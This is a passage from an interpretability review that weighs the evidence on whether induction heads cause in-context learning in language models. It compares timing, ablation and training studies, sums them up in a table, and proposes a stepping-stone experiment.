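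More complex in-context learning can take far longer to develop. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". The prompts showed three of the four combinations of size and number, and the model had to construct the fourth, so copying the nearest example would give the wrong answer.

Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word in the question began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times later than the transition Olsson and colleagues described. In a smaller model, Yang and colleagues penalised the attention of ten heads that favoured copying. The heads stopped attending to the misleading example, but the model still never produced the right form, so copying wasn't the only obstacle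 to this skill. Training succeeded in a related model when the documents defined such endings and then included questions about them.

### What the evidence supports

| Evidence | Finding | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Timing (Olsson and colleagues) | Induction heads form as the token-loss difference jumps | A link, with the direction and any common cause unresolved |
| Smeared keys (Olsson and colleagues) | One-layer models gain both, and two-layer models gain them earlier | Developmental cause of the token-loss difference in small models |
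| Ablation (Olsson and colleagues) | Removing induction heads removes most of the token-loss difference in small models without MLPs | Use |
| Ablation with overlap controlled (Yin and Steinhardt) | In larger models, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads | Little use of other induction heads for few-shot tasks |
| Clamping (Singh and colleagues) | Supplying parts of the circuit speeds up learning | Developmental cause in a synthetic copying task |
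| Removing the incentive to copy (Şahin and colleagues) | Abstractive few-shot learning survives with much less copying | Strong copying isn't necessary for it |
| Changing the data (Chen, Luo and Pan) | In-context learning shifts with the heads | Consistent with a developmental cause in small models |

The original claim has held up well when in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference. In small models, induction heads produce most of the gain during training and sustain it afterwards. The evidence is thinner for larger models, but ablations still show that induction heads matter. The claim is also less surprising than it first seemed, because the measure depends heavily on repeated text, so the claim largely means that models predict repetition better once they can copy.

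Copying clearly matters for few-shot accuracy when the answer is in the prompt. The HAPAX model correctly repeated the first of three listed words 19.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the ordinary model, although HAPAX training may also have taught it to avoid repetition. For abstractive tasks, however, the evidence is against the strong claim. Models can learn these tasks without the sudden transition and with far fewer induction heads, and large models rely mostly on function-vector heads to perform them.

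Defenders can reply that induction was always meant to include more than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads find an earlier token that is similar, not identical, to the current one, and predict something similar to what followed it. In their 13-billion-parameter model, heads that passed the test for literal copying also matched words between English, French and German. In an invented sorting task, one of these heads put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

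More recent work gives this some support. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a large overlap between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. In Gemma 2-2B, adding a function vector raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 1% to 86% without any examples. With the symbolic induction heads switched off, accuracy reached only 65%. Switching them off made no difference on ABB patterns, so the function vector could fully replace their output on ABB patterns but only partly on ABA patterns.

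If the term "induction head" covers every head that finds and continues an abstract pattern, induction heads may well explain much of few-shot learning. But the evidence from timing, smeared keys and prefix-matching scores concerns heads that copy literal sequences, and may not apply to the broader group. Researchers would need to define that group in advance and measure it separately.

Ordinary models may still use literal induction as a stepping stone, even though HAPAX models reach the same skill with much less of it. To test this, researchers could make two copies of an ordinary model just after its induction heads form and continue training both. They would hold the induction heads at their average output in one copy and do the same to an equal number of random heads in the other. They would also need to check whether other heads take over induction, and repeat the experiment over several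 seeds. If function-vector heads and abstractive accuracy were delayed only in the copy with fixed induction heads, that would give the stepping-stone account the direct support it now lacks.
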